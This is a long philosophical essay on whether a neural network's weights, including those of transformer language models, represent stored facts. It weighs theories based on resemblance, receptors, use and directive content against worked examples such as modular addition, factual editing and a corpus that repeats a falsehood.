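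Resembling a red spectrum is also different from storing a fact. The red fan-in resembles what red cards typically look like, but this resemblance carries no information about where anything is. In a transformer, a feed-forward unit's key for the Eiffel Tower might well match the model's activation pattern for the tower's name. But that pattern is inside the model, so the key would resemble another part of the model and not the tower, let alone the fact that the tower is in Paris. O'Brien and Opie studied only the weights between input and hidden units, although they expected their proposal to apply more widely.

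### Townsend's follow-up

O'Brien and Opie published one example of the match, from a network with as many hidden units as colours. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, a thesis from their university, tried the comparison on networks that sorted the same kind of spectra into five colours. In two networks with five hidden units, some fan-ins resembled one of the mean spectra, with varying closeness, but others didn't. In networks with two, three, four and 25 hidden units, Townsend found no clear similarity, and some fan-ins had quite erratic shapes.

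The three-band example suggests why. A single unit with weights (1, −1, 0) has dot products of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.2 with the mean blue, green and red spectra, which is enough to distinguish the three colours. These weights are highest in the short band and lowest in the middle band, but none of the three colours has a spectrum with that shape. Training favours weights that lead to correct answers, whether or not they resemble any colour's spectrum. A network with two hidden units also has too few to use a separate one for each of five colours.

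Townsend suggests that the typical spectra may be spread across several fan-ins in complicated combinations. This is plausible, but comparing plots by eye would not reveal it, and a test that allowed any combination could find a match too easily. If a network had 61 independent fan-ins, some combination of them would reproduce any spectrum, including that of a colour the network had never processed. A convincing test would have to fix the rule for combining fan-ins in advance, or show that later parts of the network use the combination that matches the spectrum.

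The hidden activations did much better in Townsend's tests. In colour networks with a wide range of designs, the arrangement of the typical activation patterns closely matched an independent description of how the colours relate to one another. Face-recognition networks with 5 to 25 hidden units were accurate even though the relations between their patterns for different faces varied from one network to the next, so a network can succeed at its task without one particular arrangement even in its activations. Only networks with 80 hidden units arranged the faces consistently.

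### One weight and many targets

Facchin gives a more general reason to doubt that weights resemble what they store. Resemblance requires each part of the vehicle to correspond to one part of the target, but in a network with superposition, each weight contributes to many stored items.

Relaxing the requirement would create a problem. Several parts of the vehicle can correspond to one part of the target without harm, but suppose a single weight corresponds both to the tower being in Paris and to the Brandenburg Gate being in Berlin. The weight would be accurate if either were true, so its content would be that the tower is in Paris or the gate is in Berlin. If someone moved the tower to Rome, the weight would still be accurate because the gate is still in Berlin. Philosophers call such content disjunctive, and they generally reject theories that produce it, because a representation should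 be wrong when the thing it is about has changed.

Defenders might say that only the activations need to resemble what the network represents. Facchin thinks this fails because training makes a network more accurate by changing its weights. If accuracy consists in resemblance, the weights must be among the things that resemble. Facchin also objects that the full range of activation patterns, which does resemble the colours, is a mathematical space and not a physical item, since only individual patterns ever occur in the network. Weights could still represent in some other way, as an arbitrary sign can stand for a relation between two people without resembling it.

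The objection is strong against single weights but weaker against patterns of weights. In O'Brien and Opie's example, each weight belongs to one fan-in and each fan-in matches one colour. The landmark matrix W is a better test because its two facts share weights. W is the sum of two grids, T, which produces its answer for the tower, and G, which produces its answer for the gate. If T corresponds to the tower's location and G to the gate's, the correspondence is one-to-one even though both grids contribute to the same weights. The disjunction also disappears, because moving the tower would make T wrong and leave G right.

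Facchin could object that T isn't a physical item either. The top right weight of W is 0, and nothing in the computer holds the −0.75 that T contributes to it. But a radio aerial also has only one voltage at any moment, the sum of the signals from many stations. A receiver can still pick out one station, and few people would deny that the separate broadcasts are there. The tower's key acts as the tuner for W. This suggests that the vehicle is T together with whatever in the network supplies that key, so it extends beyond the matrix.

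Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes content stored in a language model's weights from the content of its activations, and proposes that directions in the embedding space carry content. A direction is an abstraction from many numerical values, and several neurons may contribute to it. Mallory adds that some of a model's representations may be purely nominal, meaning that the relations among the vehicles don't meaningfully mirror anything. In a phone book, for example, each name picks out one person, but similar names don't indicate similar people.

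T and G are nominal in this way. Each corresponds to one landmark, but no relation between them mirrors a relation between the landmarks. The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, and it would still be 0.6 if the second landmark were in Tokyo. Starting from components instead of single weights therefore answers the objection about disjunctive content, but a source for the resemblance is still needed.

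### Geometry in the embedding table

The clearest case of weights resembling what they store comes from modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. In 2023, researchers analyzed small transformers that had learned this operation. Each network's embedding table has a row of weights for each number, and the researchers found that these rows lie around circles.

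On a clock with 12 numbers, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart. To add 9 and 5, add their angles:

270° + 150° = 420°, which is the same position as 60°, the angle for 2

A network can do this addition with the trigonometric formula cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and the trained transformers did something close to this. They used several circles at once, each with a different step between neighbouring numbers.

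Here the resemblance is in the weights themselves. Each row corresponds to one number, a turn of fixed size corresponds to adding one, and the network finds sums by combining the turns. If someone swapped the rows for 5 and 8, the network would treat 9 + 5 as 9 + 8 and answer 5 instead of 2. Nearly every other sum with a 5 or an 8 would go wrong just as predictably. Such a table meets all of Gładziejewski's conditions except perhaps the one about errors, which it meets only during training.

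Modular addition is an unusually favourable case, though, because one rule generates every fact. A model learns most facts about landmarks separately. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) examines something closer to the landmark case, in which a model memorises pairs of connected items. The pairs are the edges of a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them.

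Suppose a metro line has four stations, A, B, C and D, and the training data contain only the pairs of neighbours: A and B, B and C, and C and D. An associative memory like W would give each station an arbitrary vector and store the three pairs in a weight matrix. If the vectors are at right angles, the dot product of A with every other station is zero, so the order of the line can't be read from the vectors. A geometric memory would put the order into the embeddings. The four stations could have vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. The dot products of A with B, C and D would then be 0.87, 0.5 and 0, from which one can tell that D is furthest from A, a fact that isn't in any training example.

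The paper found geometric memory of this kind in simple neural networks, in transformers and in Mamba, a different design for models that process sequences. The result is surprising because a table of pairs would also memorise the data, and the paper found no obvious pressure from the models' design, the optimisation or the training signal that would explain the preference for geometry. It connects the effect to Node2Vec, an older method for turning graphs into vectors, which has a bias towards certain broad patterns in a graph. It also warns that a picture of the embeddings can show that a geometry exists, but not how much of the graph it covers. Examining dot products is a better test of that coverage.

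There is some evidence that models use this geometry. In the paper, models succeeded at a task that requires reasoning over facts stored in the weights, without any training on the intermediate steps. Getting from A to D takes three look-ups in a table of pairs, whereas the right geometry could make the relation available at once. The models' success therefore fits the idea that they use relations among the embeddings. A more direct test would be to swap two embeddings and predict the resulting mistakes, as with 5 and 8.

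Ravfogel and colleagues' geometric account of factual recall does not address whether weights resemble what they store. Their facts were random, so the facts contained no pattern that relations among the subjects could mirror.

### How much structure one fact has

The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris involves two objects and one relation. Almost anything with two parts can share this structure, including a doorbell's button and bell. The grid T shares it by linking a key to a value. But the facts that the Brandenburg Gate is in Berlin and that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw also have this structure, so T resembles them equally well. Resemblance therefore can't make T about the tower. If anything does, it is the rest of the network, which turns the tower's name into T's key and T's output into the word "Paris".

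A defender of resemblance can reply that a single fact is part of a larger structure, like a dot on a map. A dot on a map of Europe stands for a particular place because of its position among the other dots, while a dot alone on a blank sheet could stand for anything. The vehicle of representation would then be the larger structure, and the tower's location would be one of the things it represents.

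If this reply is right, editing a fact in the weights should be like moving a landmark on a map. Moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin on a map also changes its distance from every other landmark, and the same dot helps to answer both "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "What is there to see in Paris?" The evidence from editing only partly fits this prediction. The edits that Meng and colleagues made worked in only one direction, and Cohen and colleagues found inconsistent effects on what follows from an edited fact. Both results fit a table of pairs better than a map, although an edit may add a strong new entry and leave an existing map unchanged.

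Morris and colleagues measured the capacity of models and showed that they can also memorise random data. Such data have no wider structure to mirror, so storage in weights doesn't depend on resemblance, except in the trivial sense that any two things resemble each other. Resemblance could still explain how some facts are represented. Dates, family relationships and distances between cities have a structure that a model could lay out in its embeddings, and a model that did so could work out relations that its training text never mentioned. Facts about which landmark is in which city have less of this structure and are closer to a list.

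### Whether structural representations are only receptors

Even a resemblance that a system clearly uses may not be enough for representation, if Morgan is right that structural representations are no different from receptors. In one of Ramsey's own examples, someone plants a tree to have shade at a certain time of day. They rely on how the tree's shadow depends on the sun, but they don't use the shadow to find out where the sun is. Ramsey takes this to show that a state can have a function because it responds to something, and still not represent that thing.

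Morgan points out that the shadow's length also mirrors the sun's height, so the example counts just as much against structural representations. Defenders may answer that a structural representation has to guide behaviour towards its target, which the shadow doesn't do. But Dretske's theory of receptors has a very similar requirement.

Morgan's best case is the circadian clock, a biochemical mechanism that keeps a rhythm of about 24 hours and adjusts to daylight. The psychologist C. Randy Gallistel holds that a representation is a structural match that is sustained by causal relations and guides behaviour, and he counts the clock as one. It also qualifies under Dretske's theory. A Somalian cavefish that has evolved in darkness for millions of years has a 47-hour clock, which doesn't qualify under either theory because it no longer follows the day. Receptors with only two states have less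 structure, but Morgan sees this as a difference of degree. A car's oil light makes fewer distinctions than its fuel gauge, but both are measuring instruments.

Morgan considers Gallistel's theory the strongest version of the structural view, but the theory fits weights poorly. It requires changes in the target to influence the vehicle, and a model's weights don't change after training. The groove in Ramsey's toy car doesn't respond to the road either. Anyone who thinks the groove represents the road must therefore count past influence, such as the work of whoever cut the groove. Training could then count as past influence on the weights.

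In Facchin's version of the argument, some receptors meet all of Gładziejewski's conditions. The metal strip in a thermostat gets longer as the room gets hotter, so the order of its lengths matches the order of the temperatures. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski reply that this resemblance plays no part in making the thermostat work. The lengths could be matched to temperatures in a jumbled order, and the thermostat would still work as long as each length triggered the right response. Facchin answers that every working receptor relies at least on its states occurring in the same order as the conditions they correspond to. If the room goes from cold to warm to hot and the strip goes through the corresponding states in a different order, the heating will come on at the wrong moment.

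Facchin uses robots to show that receptors can meet the other conditions. Researchers had evolved one robot's control network to follow a moving target. The robot had a touch-sensitive unit that fed its noisy output back into itself, which made the robot search even when no target was in view. A second robot compared its sensor signals with those the rest of its system predicted, and the difference drove its motors. At the start of each maze trial, it had no contact with the reward it would later find. According to Facchin, this second robot's receptors met all the conditions together.

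Facchin uses the example of a smoke alarm to argue against concluding from these robots that some receptors are representations after all. The alarm is for places where fires also give off heavy, toxic fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out, so a detector on the ceiling misses them. An added capacitor stores charge while the alarm rings and then keeps it ringing for a while. A longer fire leaves both more charge and more fumes, so the charge tracks fumes that the device never touches. A timer and a heat sensor can correct false alarms by switching off the alarm if the room doesn't get hot. The capacitor then meets all of the conditions, even though it is working as a battery.

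Facchin doubts that adding the correcting circuit would turn the capacitor from a battery into a representation of the fumes, because the circuit doesn't change how the capacitor works. The same reasoning supports the claim that weights can meet the condition about errors. Ending a model's training doesn't change how its weights produce the next answer, so if they were representations while training could still correct them, they should still be representations afterwards.

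Facchin withdraws part of the argument in a later paper, *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, which distinguishes four things that philosophers have called structural representations. A structural map is a single item whose parts mirror the parts of its target. In a structural simulation, the steps of a computation mirror changes in something else. In a structural space, the range of states that a detector can take mirrors a range of conditions, such as temperatures. In structural dynamics, the order in which a detector changes state mirrors the order of events. Facchin now considers it a mistake to call detectors structural maps, because no single state of a detector resembles what it detects. For example, no single length of a metal strip resembles a temperature, although the series of its lengths resembles the series of temperatures.

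This makes the argument from receptors a much weaker objection to the claim that weights represent facts. A trained model's weights influence the steps of a computation but don't pass through a series of states themselves during use, so they can't resemble anything in the way a detector does. They are all present together, though, like the parts of a map, and a table of numbers arranged in a circle could be a structural map even if no thermostat contains one. Facchin still rejects representational accounts of the mind and thinks individual structural maps are hard to find in neural networks.

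The house key is a harder case than the thermostat, because its notches are also present together and match the pins of the lock. But the key lacks decoupling, since the match does nothing until the key is in the lock. A fan-in is rather like the key in this respect, because it acts when an input with the right shape arrives. The circle of numbers is less like the key, because the network uses the relations among the rows to get from 9 and 5 to 2, which was not part of the input.

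## Whether anything in the network uses weights as representations

The network that learned to add on a clock relied on relations among its weights to add 9 and 5 and get 2. That is a kind of use, but a lock also relies on the notches of its key. Philosophers who explain representation by use therefore have to say which kinds of use count. They start from what happens after a state occurs, rather than from what causes it or what it resembles, and ask which part of the system responds to the state, what that part is for, and when its response succeeds.

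### Producers and consumers

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the distinction with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call and look down when they hear the snake call. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkey that responds is the consumer. The response determines what the call represents. The leopard call is true when running into a tree helps the monkey survive, which is when a leopard is nearby. If antelopes sometimes set off the same call, the call doesn't therefore mean "leopard or antelope", because running into a tree doesn't help the monkey survive when only an antelope is nearby.

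A theory like this needs a standard of success, which usually comes from functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of such theories usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Language models haven't evolved, so whether their parts have functions in this sense depends on which other processes are similar enough.

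On Shea's account, a representation is an internal item that stands in an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation or structural correspondence. It takes part in internal processes that help the system perform some task, and selection or learning has stabilised the system's performance of that task, roughly by keeping what worked. A receptor and a map could both qualify if their relation to the world helps explain why the system succeeds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training a language model is selection of this kind, and that it gives the model's internal states functions they can fail to perform.

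If content depends on history, some odd consequences follow. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person created by a chance lightning strike in a swamp. Swampman has no history of evolution or learning, so on the strictest view its brain states have no content. Shea accepts this for the first moments, but holds that the states would acquire content as Swampman learned from its successes and failures.

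Something similar happens routinely in research on language models. A rank-one edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin gives some weights values that no training step selected. If only training could give weights a function, the edited association would have none, although it works just like the associations around it. It seems better to say that the engineer's purpose supplies the function, or that the new association takes over the function of the one it replaced.

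The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, starts instead from what people want the concept to do. Her workshop slides distinguish four notions: a person's own thoughts, neural activity that covaries with something, anything with a particular functional role such as carrying information for a user, and a scheme that pairs contents with physical configurations. A trained network's weights easily fit the fourth notion, since an engineer can pair facts with patterns in the weights. The third notion is the one at issue here, and it requires a user. Cao also notes that many useful biological processes involve no representations, so showing that weights are useful to a model is not enough to show that they are representations.

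### What could consume a weight

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, define the user of a representation as whatever process or entity takes the representation as input and performs the task. This definition doesn't require a small reader inside the system, but it leaves several candidates for the user of a weight.

The arithmetic comes closest to using weights as representations. On ordinary hardware, a program fetches the weights from memory and multiplies them by activations, so something does read them. However, the multiplication routine treats all numbers alike, and its success doesn't depend on where a landmark is. Engineers could also build the same network as a circuit with fixed resistors in place of stored weights, and then nothing would fetch weights at all. A network shouldn't gain or lose representations of landmarks when someone moves it to a different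 chip, so being fetched can't be what makes weights representations.

Later layers are a better candidate for using the weights as representations. When the tower's key reaches component T of the landmark matrix, the matrix outputs a vector that makes Paris a more likely answer. Later attention heads can pass this vector to the position where the model produces its answer. These heads do contribute to a task that can succeed or fail.

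But they receive an activation. A critic could therefore say that the weights are part of the producer, like a vervet monkey's throat. The shape of the throat determines how the call sounds, but the other monkeys respond only to the call.

A defender could instead compare the weights to a page, which counts as a representation even though a reader receives only the light it reflects. The light carries a temporary copy of the page's lasting contents, so the comparison depends on whether later layers receive a copy of what the weights hold. For some weights, they do. When a token enters a transformer, the model copies a row of the embedding table into the running total. A feed-forward unit also adds its outgoing weights, the value half of a stored association, after multiplying them all by one number that measures how well the input matched. The incoming weights, the key half, are used only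 to compute that number and are not copied to later layers. The value half is therefore more like a page, and the key half is more like the catalogue entry that leads a reader to it.

*Evolving Enactivism* quotes Cao's earlier conclusion, from 2012, that the best example of a system that uses semantic information is the whole organism, not the brain or its parts. A receiver of signals needs the ability to gain something by acting on them and some flexibility in how it responds. Cao thinks single neurons have so little of either that they could receive only "vanishingly little" content.

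An attention head would do badly by this standard, because it performs one fixed computation and gains nothing when the answer is right. A whole model is more flexible, since it can use the tower's location to answer a question, plan a trip or correct someone's essay. Its competence is harder to assess, because a model whose weights no longer change also gains nothing from a correct answer, although rewards and corrections during training shaped how it responds. Whether that history is enough depends on whether a consumer must benefit now or need only have benefited in the past. Shea's emphasis on stabilisation suggests that past benefit can be enough.

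Baker and colleagues also allow for users outside the system, and warn that a representation's content can change with the user. For example, an authentication device might use a person's brain waves as a signature, whatever they represent in the brain. The language models that researchers used to read the weights of small networks are outside users in this sense.

### Message or machinery

In the product Wx, W is a matrix of weights and x is the activation vector that reaches it. On one reading, W holds messages and x is the request that looks one of them up. On the other, x is the message and W is machinery that converts it into another form. The formula doesn't favour either reading. For a component with key k and value v,

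(v kᵀ) x = v (k · x)

The right-hand side can describe a stored value v, which the layer outputs to the extent that x matches the key k. It can equally describe a device that measures how much of x lies along k and outputs that amount in the direction v.

The matrix's behavior across many inputs is more informative. Suppose a matrix turns every position on a clock by 30°, and so adds one to any number on a 12-hour dial. It is machinery, with no separate item for 3 or for 7. A change to it affects every sum, and the same four numbers would work for positions it had never processed. The landmark matrix, by contrast, has a component for each landmark, and an engineer can replace one without changing the answer for the other. Similarly, the holes in a piano roll are part of the mechanism that plays the tune, but the owner can put in a different roll and the same piano will play something else.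 When one part can change in this way while everything that responds to it stays the same, it makes sense to say that the part carries a message.

By this test, different weights in one network can have different roles. Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the facts in a small transformer by rewriting its subjects' vectors. In that network, the embedding table held the messages and the feed-forward layer selected among them. If large models worked the same way, someone who looked for the tower's location in the feed-forward weights would find only the machinery for selecting it.

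If the weights hold a message, several processes after retrieval should be able to use the same item for different tasks. A researcher could test this by replacing the component for the Eiffel Tower and then asking the model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", to say whether the tower is in Germany, to estimate the train journey from Lyon and to name the river beside it. If all four answers changed to fit the new location, that would support the view that the weights hold a message. If only the first changed, the component would look more like a link between two phrases. In existing editing results, only some of the consequences follow from an edit.

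Even four suitable changes could be misleading, because all four prompts might first lead to an internal state for "Paris" on which everything else depends. The stored item would then have only one immediate consumer, the "Paris" state, which would itself have many consumers. To rule this out, the researcher would have to disable the route from the stored item to one kind of answer and check that the others still worked. A single route wouldn't prove that the weights are mere machinery, since stored information can be accessible by only one route, but it would remove one of the best reasons for treating the stored item as a message.

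### When the training text repeats a falsehood

On a theory based on use, the content of the weights depends on whether success means producing the sentence people usually write or producing a true one. For most facts about landmarks this makes little practical difference, because the usual sentence is also true. The two standards give different results when people often repeat a falsehood.

Suppose that a training corpus contains 1,000 sentences that give the location of the Eiffel Tower. Of these, 900 say Rome and 100 say Paris. Model A gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, and Model B does the reverse. Language models usually train to reduce the average of −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. On these sentences,

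loss of A = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33
loss of B = −(0.9 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.9) = 2.08

Model A predicts this text much better than B does. Its probabilities match the corpus exactly, so no other probabilities would have a lower loss. Training on the corpus would therefore turn B into something like A. But B would be more useful to anyone who wants to know where the tower is.

What the weights behind A's answer represent, and whether they are wrong, depends on which of these tasks supplies their function.

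| Function | Content of the weights behind "Rome" | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word | Sentences about the tower's location usually continue with "Rome" | Yes |
| Answer truthfully | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | No |

If the function of the weights is prediction, their content concerns text, so the tower's location doesn't affect whether they are accurate. It would therefore be a mistake to say that they represent the tower as being in Rome and that this is correct for the purposes of prediction. They could still misrepresent the corpus, as they would if interference from another landmark made the model assign "Madrid" a probability of 0.9.

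For a model that has only learned to predict text, the first row of the table seems right. On Shea's account, the relation that matters is the one that explains the system's success, and A succeeds with "Rome" because its weights match what people wrote. The tower's location can't explain that success, since the tower isn't in Rome. When the text is reliable, the weights also match the tower's location, but training would have kept the same weights even if every writer had been wrong.

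A defender of the second row could reply that functions belong to general mechanisms rather than to each stored item. A model stores millions of associations in much the same way, and most of them predict text well because people mostly write what is true. A false association would then be a failure of a mechanism that usually works by tracking the world, much as a false leopard alarm is a failure of a practice that usually protects monkeys.

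Fiction is a problem for this reply. The same mechanism stores the fact that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, which improves prediction, although no such person ever lived there. If the mechanism's function were to record how the world is, storing this would be an error, but nothing in ordinary pretraining (the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text) treats it as one.

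Later training can change the function. Developers usually continue training a model after this stage, and they may reward answers that graders judge accurate. Mollo and Millière think such tuning gives models tasks that involve the world and not only text. Its effect on the association with Rome depends on how the training goes.

If training includes a question about the tower, a grader will mark "Rome" as wrong and the weights will change. There is a better case that the new association with Paris is about the tower, because it results from a check against the facts, whereas nobody checked the association learned from the corpus. Strictly speaking, the grader checks the answer against their own opinion. If the graders also believed that the tower was in Rome, they would reinforce the false association, and someone could describe its function as pleasing graders. However, developers choose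 graders for their accuracy and would replace those who turned out to be wrong.

Suppose instead that the training covers thousands of other questions but never mentions the tower. The weights behind "Rome" may hardly change. If content depends only on how each item came about, they still accurately represent the corpus. On Millikan's view, content depends on the consumer, which here is the later layers. If those layers now have the function of producing true answers, they can succeed with this item only if the tower is in Rome, so the item now misrepresents the tower. Training elsewhere in the network has changed the item's content from true to false without changing the item itself. Similarly, a list of false rumours may accurately record what people said, but it becomes inaccurate if someone files it as a list of facts.

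The training might also leave the association in place and teach the rest of the model to suppress it. The model would then say "Paris" when asked where the tower is, but could still say "Rome" when asked what most people wrongly believe. For the second question, the old association would be accurate again. Baker and colleagues discuss how representations can take on new roles, such as the brain area that may have evolved to deal with faces and objects but now helps people to read. They don't think such reuse is necessarily misuse or misrepresentation. If a stored association can be right for one task and wrong for another, then asking whether it is accurate makes sense only for a specified task.

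### Harding's criteria applied to weights

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this dependence on a task explicit. On her account, part of a language model represents a property of the input if the part carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the part could in principle misrepresent the property. She presents these criteria as elements that many theories share, not as a definition.

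One of her examples is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the model's activations so that they indicate a noun, without changing anything else about them, and see whether the model now classifies the sentence as grammatical. The criteria were written for activations, so each needs some adjustment to apply to weights.

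For information, Harding uses a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict a property from activations. The probe has to succeed on examples that were not part of its training. Its success gives a lower limit for the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Harding notes that a single activation vector carries no information by this measure, because information requires variation. Weights that stay fixed from prompt to prompt carry none for the same reason.

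Comparing many training runs, as in the discussion of receptors, would provide variation, and so would comparing many stored items within one model. Suppose a model stores the locations of 400 landmarks, 100 in each of four cities, and researchers can isolate a component of the weights for each landmark. Uncertainty about a landmark's city is 2 bits. If a probe trained on 300 of the components named the right city for each of the other 100, it would show that each component carries about 2 bits about location. The probe could succeed only if the components for landmarks in the same city had similar values. A model with an unrelated code for every landmark could answer questions about their locations just as well and still fail the test, so failure would not show that the information was missing.

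To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding proposes removing that information while preserving information about other properties. If the network does use it, the output should get worse in a way that matches what was removed. If the researcher removes information about whether a noun is singular or plural, for example, the model should give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If "was" becomes the more likely choice, the researcher has probably disturbed something else.

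The landmark matrix shows how this would work for weights. Subtracting T leaves the Brandenburg Gate's answer at (0.6, 1) and reduces the Eiffel Tower's to (0, 0), which favours neither city. This is the expected kind of damage. Suppose the researcher instead sets the top row of W to zero. This changes only the left-hand weight, because the right-hand one is already zero. The tower's answer becomes (0, 0.6), which favours Berlin, and the gate's becomes (0, 1). This second intervention affects the tower's answer more than making it uncertain would, but it is worse evidence about use because it adds an error and disturbs another landmark.

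With a large model, the researcher would also have to check that it still gives the same height and designer for the tower. The backup paths that Hochman and colleagues found are another problem. If a second path supplies "Paris" once the first is removed, the output may not get worse at all, and the test would wrongly suggest that the model had not been using the first path.

Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the information and seeing whether the output improves. Model A learned from the false corpus, and editing its weights so that it behaves like Model B raises the probability of the true answer from 0.1 to 0.9, but also raises the average prediction loss on the corpus from 0.33 to 2.08. So the weights misrepresent the tower's location if the task is to answer truthfully, but not if it is to predict the corpus. Harding chooses the task in advance, partly to avoid the dispute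 about which tasks can connect a model to the world. She points out that pretraining and tuning have different objectives, and that people often want to explain how a model performs tasks that neither stage trained it for.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building a task into the criteria makes claims about representation much less general, and so less useful in explanations. It also drops the requirement that representations be capable of misrepresenting, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. For weights, the first objection has some force. One reason to say that a model has stored the tower's location is to explain its success at many tasks, and a separate representation for each task would miss what they have in common. Evidence that several tasks draw on one item would largely answer the objection. Dropping the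 misrepresentation requirement seems less attractive, because there would then be no difference between a model that has stored something false and one that has merely stored an association its users didn't want.

### Stored instructions

The key-value formula suggests that the weights might hold an instruction to write a certain value whenever a certain key arrives, rather than a description of where the tower is. Ward calls states that shape what a system does directive, and states that carry information about the world descriptive. Blueprints can be directive representations, and so can the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner, which show travellers where to stand. Both stay the same while people use them, so the weights being fixed doesn't count against this idea.

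But many things shape what a system does without representing anything. Ward calls a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour a trigger. The heartbeat distributes oxygen, but it isn't a command to the blood. A motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, but Ward denies that its firing represents the command to contract. Triggers differ from directive states in the same way that mere receptors differ from descriptive ones.

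To count as a directive representation on Ward's test, a state must make a specific causal contribution to some outcome and be able to bring that outcome about through different behaviours. For example, activity in the premotor cortex (a brain area involved in planning movement) can lead to grasping with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object and on whether a finger is injured. Saying that this activity represents grasping helps explain how the animal manages to grasp things in such varied conditions. If a state could produce its result in only one way, an ordinary causal explanation would be enough. The different behaviours needn't ever occur, as long as they would occur if circumstances required them.

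Roughly, a state's contribution to an outcome is specific when small changes to the state make correspondingly small changes to the outcome. Parts of the brain that maintain balance help a person throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they contribute to almost every action. The same is true of the weights that keep a transformer's signals at a workable strength. The contribution of a component such as T is much more specific, since replacing it with another can change the location the model gives for the tower to Berlin, Rome or anywhere else the model has a vector for.

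The second part of the test is harder for T to pass. When the tower's key arrives, the layer always adds T's output to the running total. Ward reaches a similar conclusion about the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with spinning arms. The arms open the valve in only one way, through a fixed linkage, so they don't represent how far it should open. "Given this key, write that value" describes T well, but by Ward's test that makes T a trigger rather than a representation.

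T might still represent a more distant outcome, such as a reader learning where the tower is. The model could bring this about by writing "Paris", by writing "the French capital", by answering in Japanese, or by listing the tower among things to see on a weekend in France. If T contributed to whichever of these suited the request, it would bring about one outcome through different behaviours. Ward allows outcomes at very different levels, from grasping an object to buying a train ticket. Later layers, not T, would adjust the behaviour to the request, but the premotor cortex also depends on later neural activity to adapt the grasp.

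Ward recognises that this flexibility creates a problem, because almost any trigger passes the test if behaviours can differ in tiny ways. For example, someone could call beating 80 or 90 times a minute different ways for the heart to distribute oxygen. Similarly, a language model may have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a leading space, and producing one or the other is hardly a sign of flexibility. Ward replies that the purpose of the explanation settles which differences matter. A second reply is that two behaviours differ only if a consumer treats them as different, though Ward admits that this could be circular.

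Backup paths don't help T pass Ward's test. The test requires one item that can work through several behaviours, whereas backup paths let several items produce the same output. This makes the output more reliable, but it doesn't make any of the items more flexible.

A better test of the directive reading would be to ask the model for a wrong answer. If a user wants a false location for the tower to use in a quiz, the model might use the stored item to avoid "Paris". The item would then help to produce "Paris" on one occasion and to prevent it on another, so it would not direct the model towards any single outcome. The descriptive content, that the tower is in Paris, would fit both cases. As Ward explains, a number of philosophers follow David Lewis in treating a signal as a command when the receiver always acts on it in the same way, and as a statement when the receiver's action depends on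 the situation. So the more flexibly a model uses a stored fact, the less reason there is to call the fact an instruction. Some states may be both descriptions and instructions, a possibility Millikan has defended, but a link from key to value looks less like a trigger and more like a description when many processes can use it for different ends.

### Information that nothing uses

A model can also store information that has no effect on what it does. Whether such information counts as represented depends on the concept of representation, and Baker and colleagues distinguish three. Under the first, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. The second also requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The third requires the state to actually affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues don't rank these concepts,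 since each suits different research.

The weights of a trained network clearly satisfy the first. Baker and colleagues set a very low standard at this level, counting any function of some data that varies with the data, and the weights vary with the training text. Mallory similarly distinguishes what a medium allows from what a system exploits, since a medium can vary in ways that no operation responds to. For example, someone could hide a message in the order of a network's hidden units. That order makes no difference to the output, so the weights would carry the message without the network being sensitive to it.

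The second concept depends on what the rest of the system can decode. Baker and colleagues give the example of an encrypted file, which may represent its original contents for someone who has the key and the means to decrypt it, but not for anyone else. Similarly, a powerful enough outside decoder might recover the name of a city from a network's weights even if the network itself could never produce it. Many studies allow only simple decoders for this reason, though that choice is still an assumption about what the network can decode.

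The problem is worse in larger models. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that different AI models increasingly represent the same underlying reality as they grow. The main evidence is that models come to group inputs in similar ways. Landau and Keren object that such similarities don't establish what any state is about or what the rest of the model does with it. They also cite a 2026 study which found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and that many of the similarities disappeared after controlling for this. The study concerned activations, but searching billions of weights for a pattern that matches some fact would carry the same risk of chance matches.

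The third concept excludes both hidden messages and chance matches. If it required a model to be using an item at that moment, it would also exclude a great deal more, because a model answering a question about the Brandenburg Gate doesn't use what it has stored about the Eiffel Tower. An item can be a representation while it is not in use, like a map in a drawer, so the concept must require only that the model would use the item if given the right prompt. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which a person has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound without knowing what it means. The memory does little at first but becomes useful once the person learns the language. They think the second concept handles such cases better than the third.

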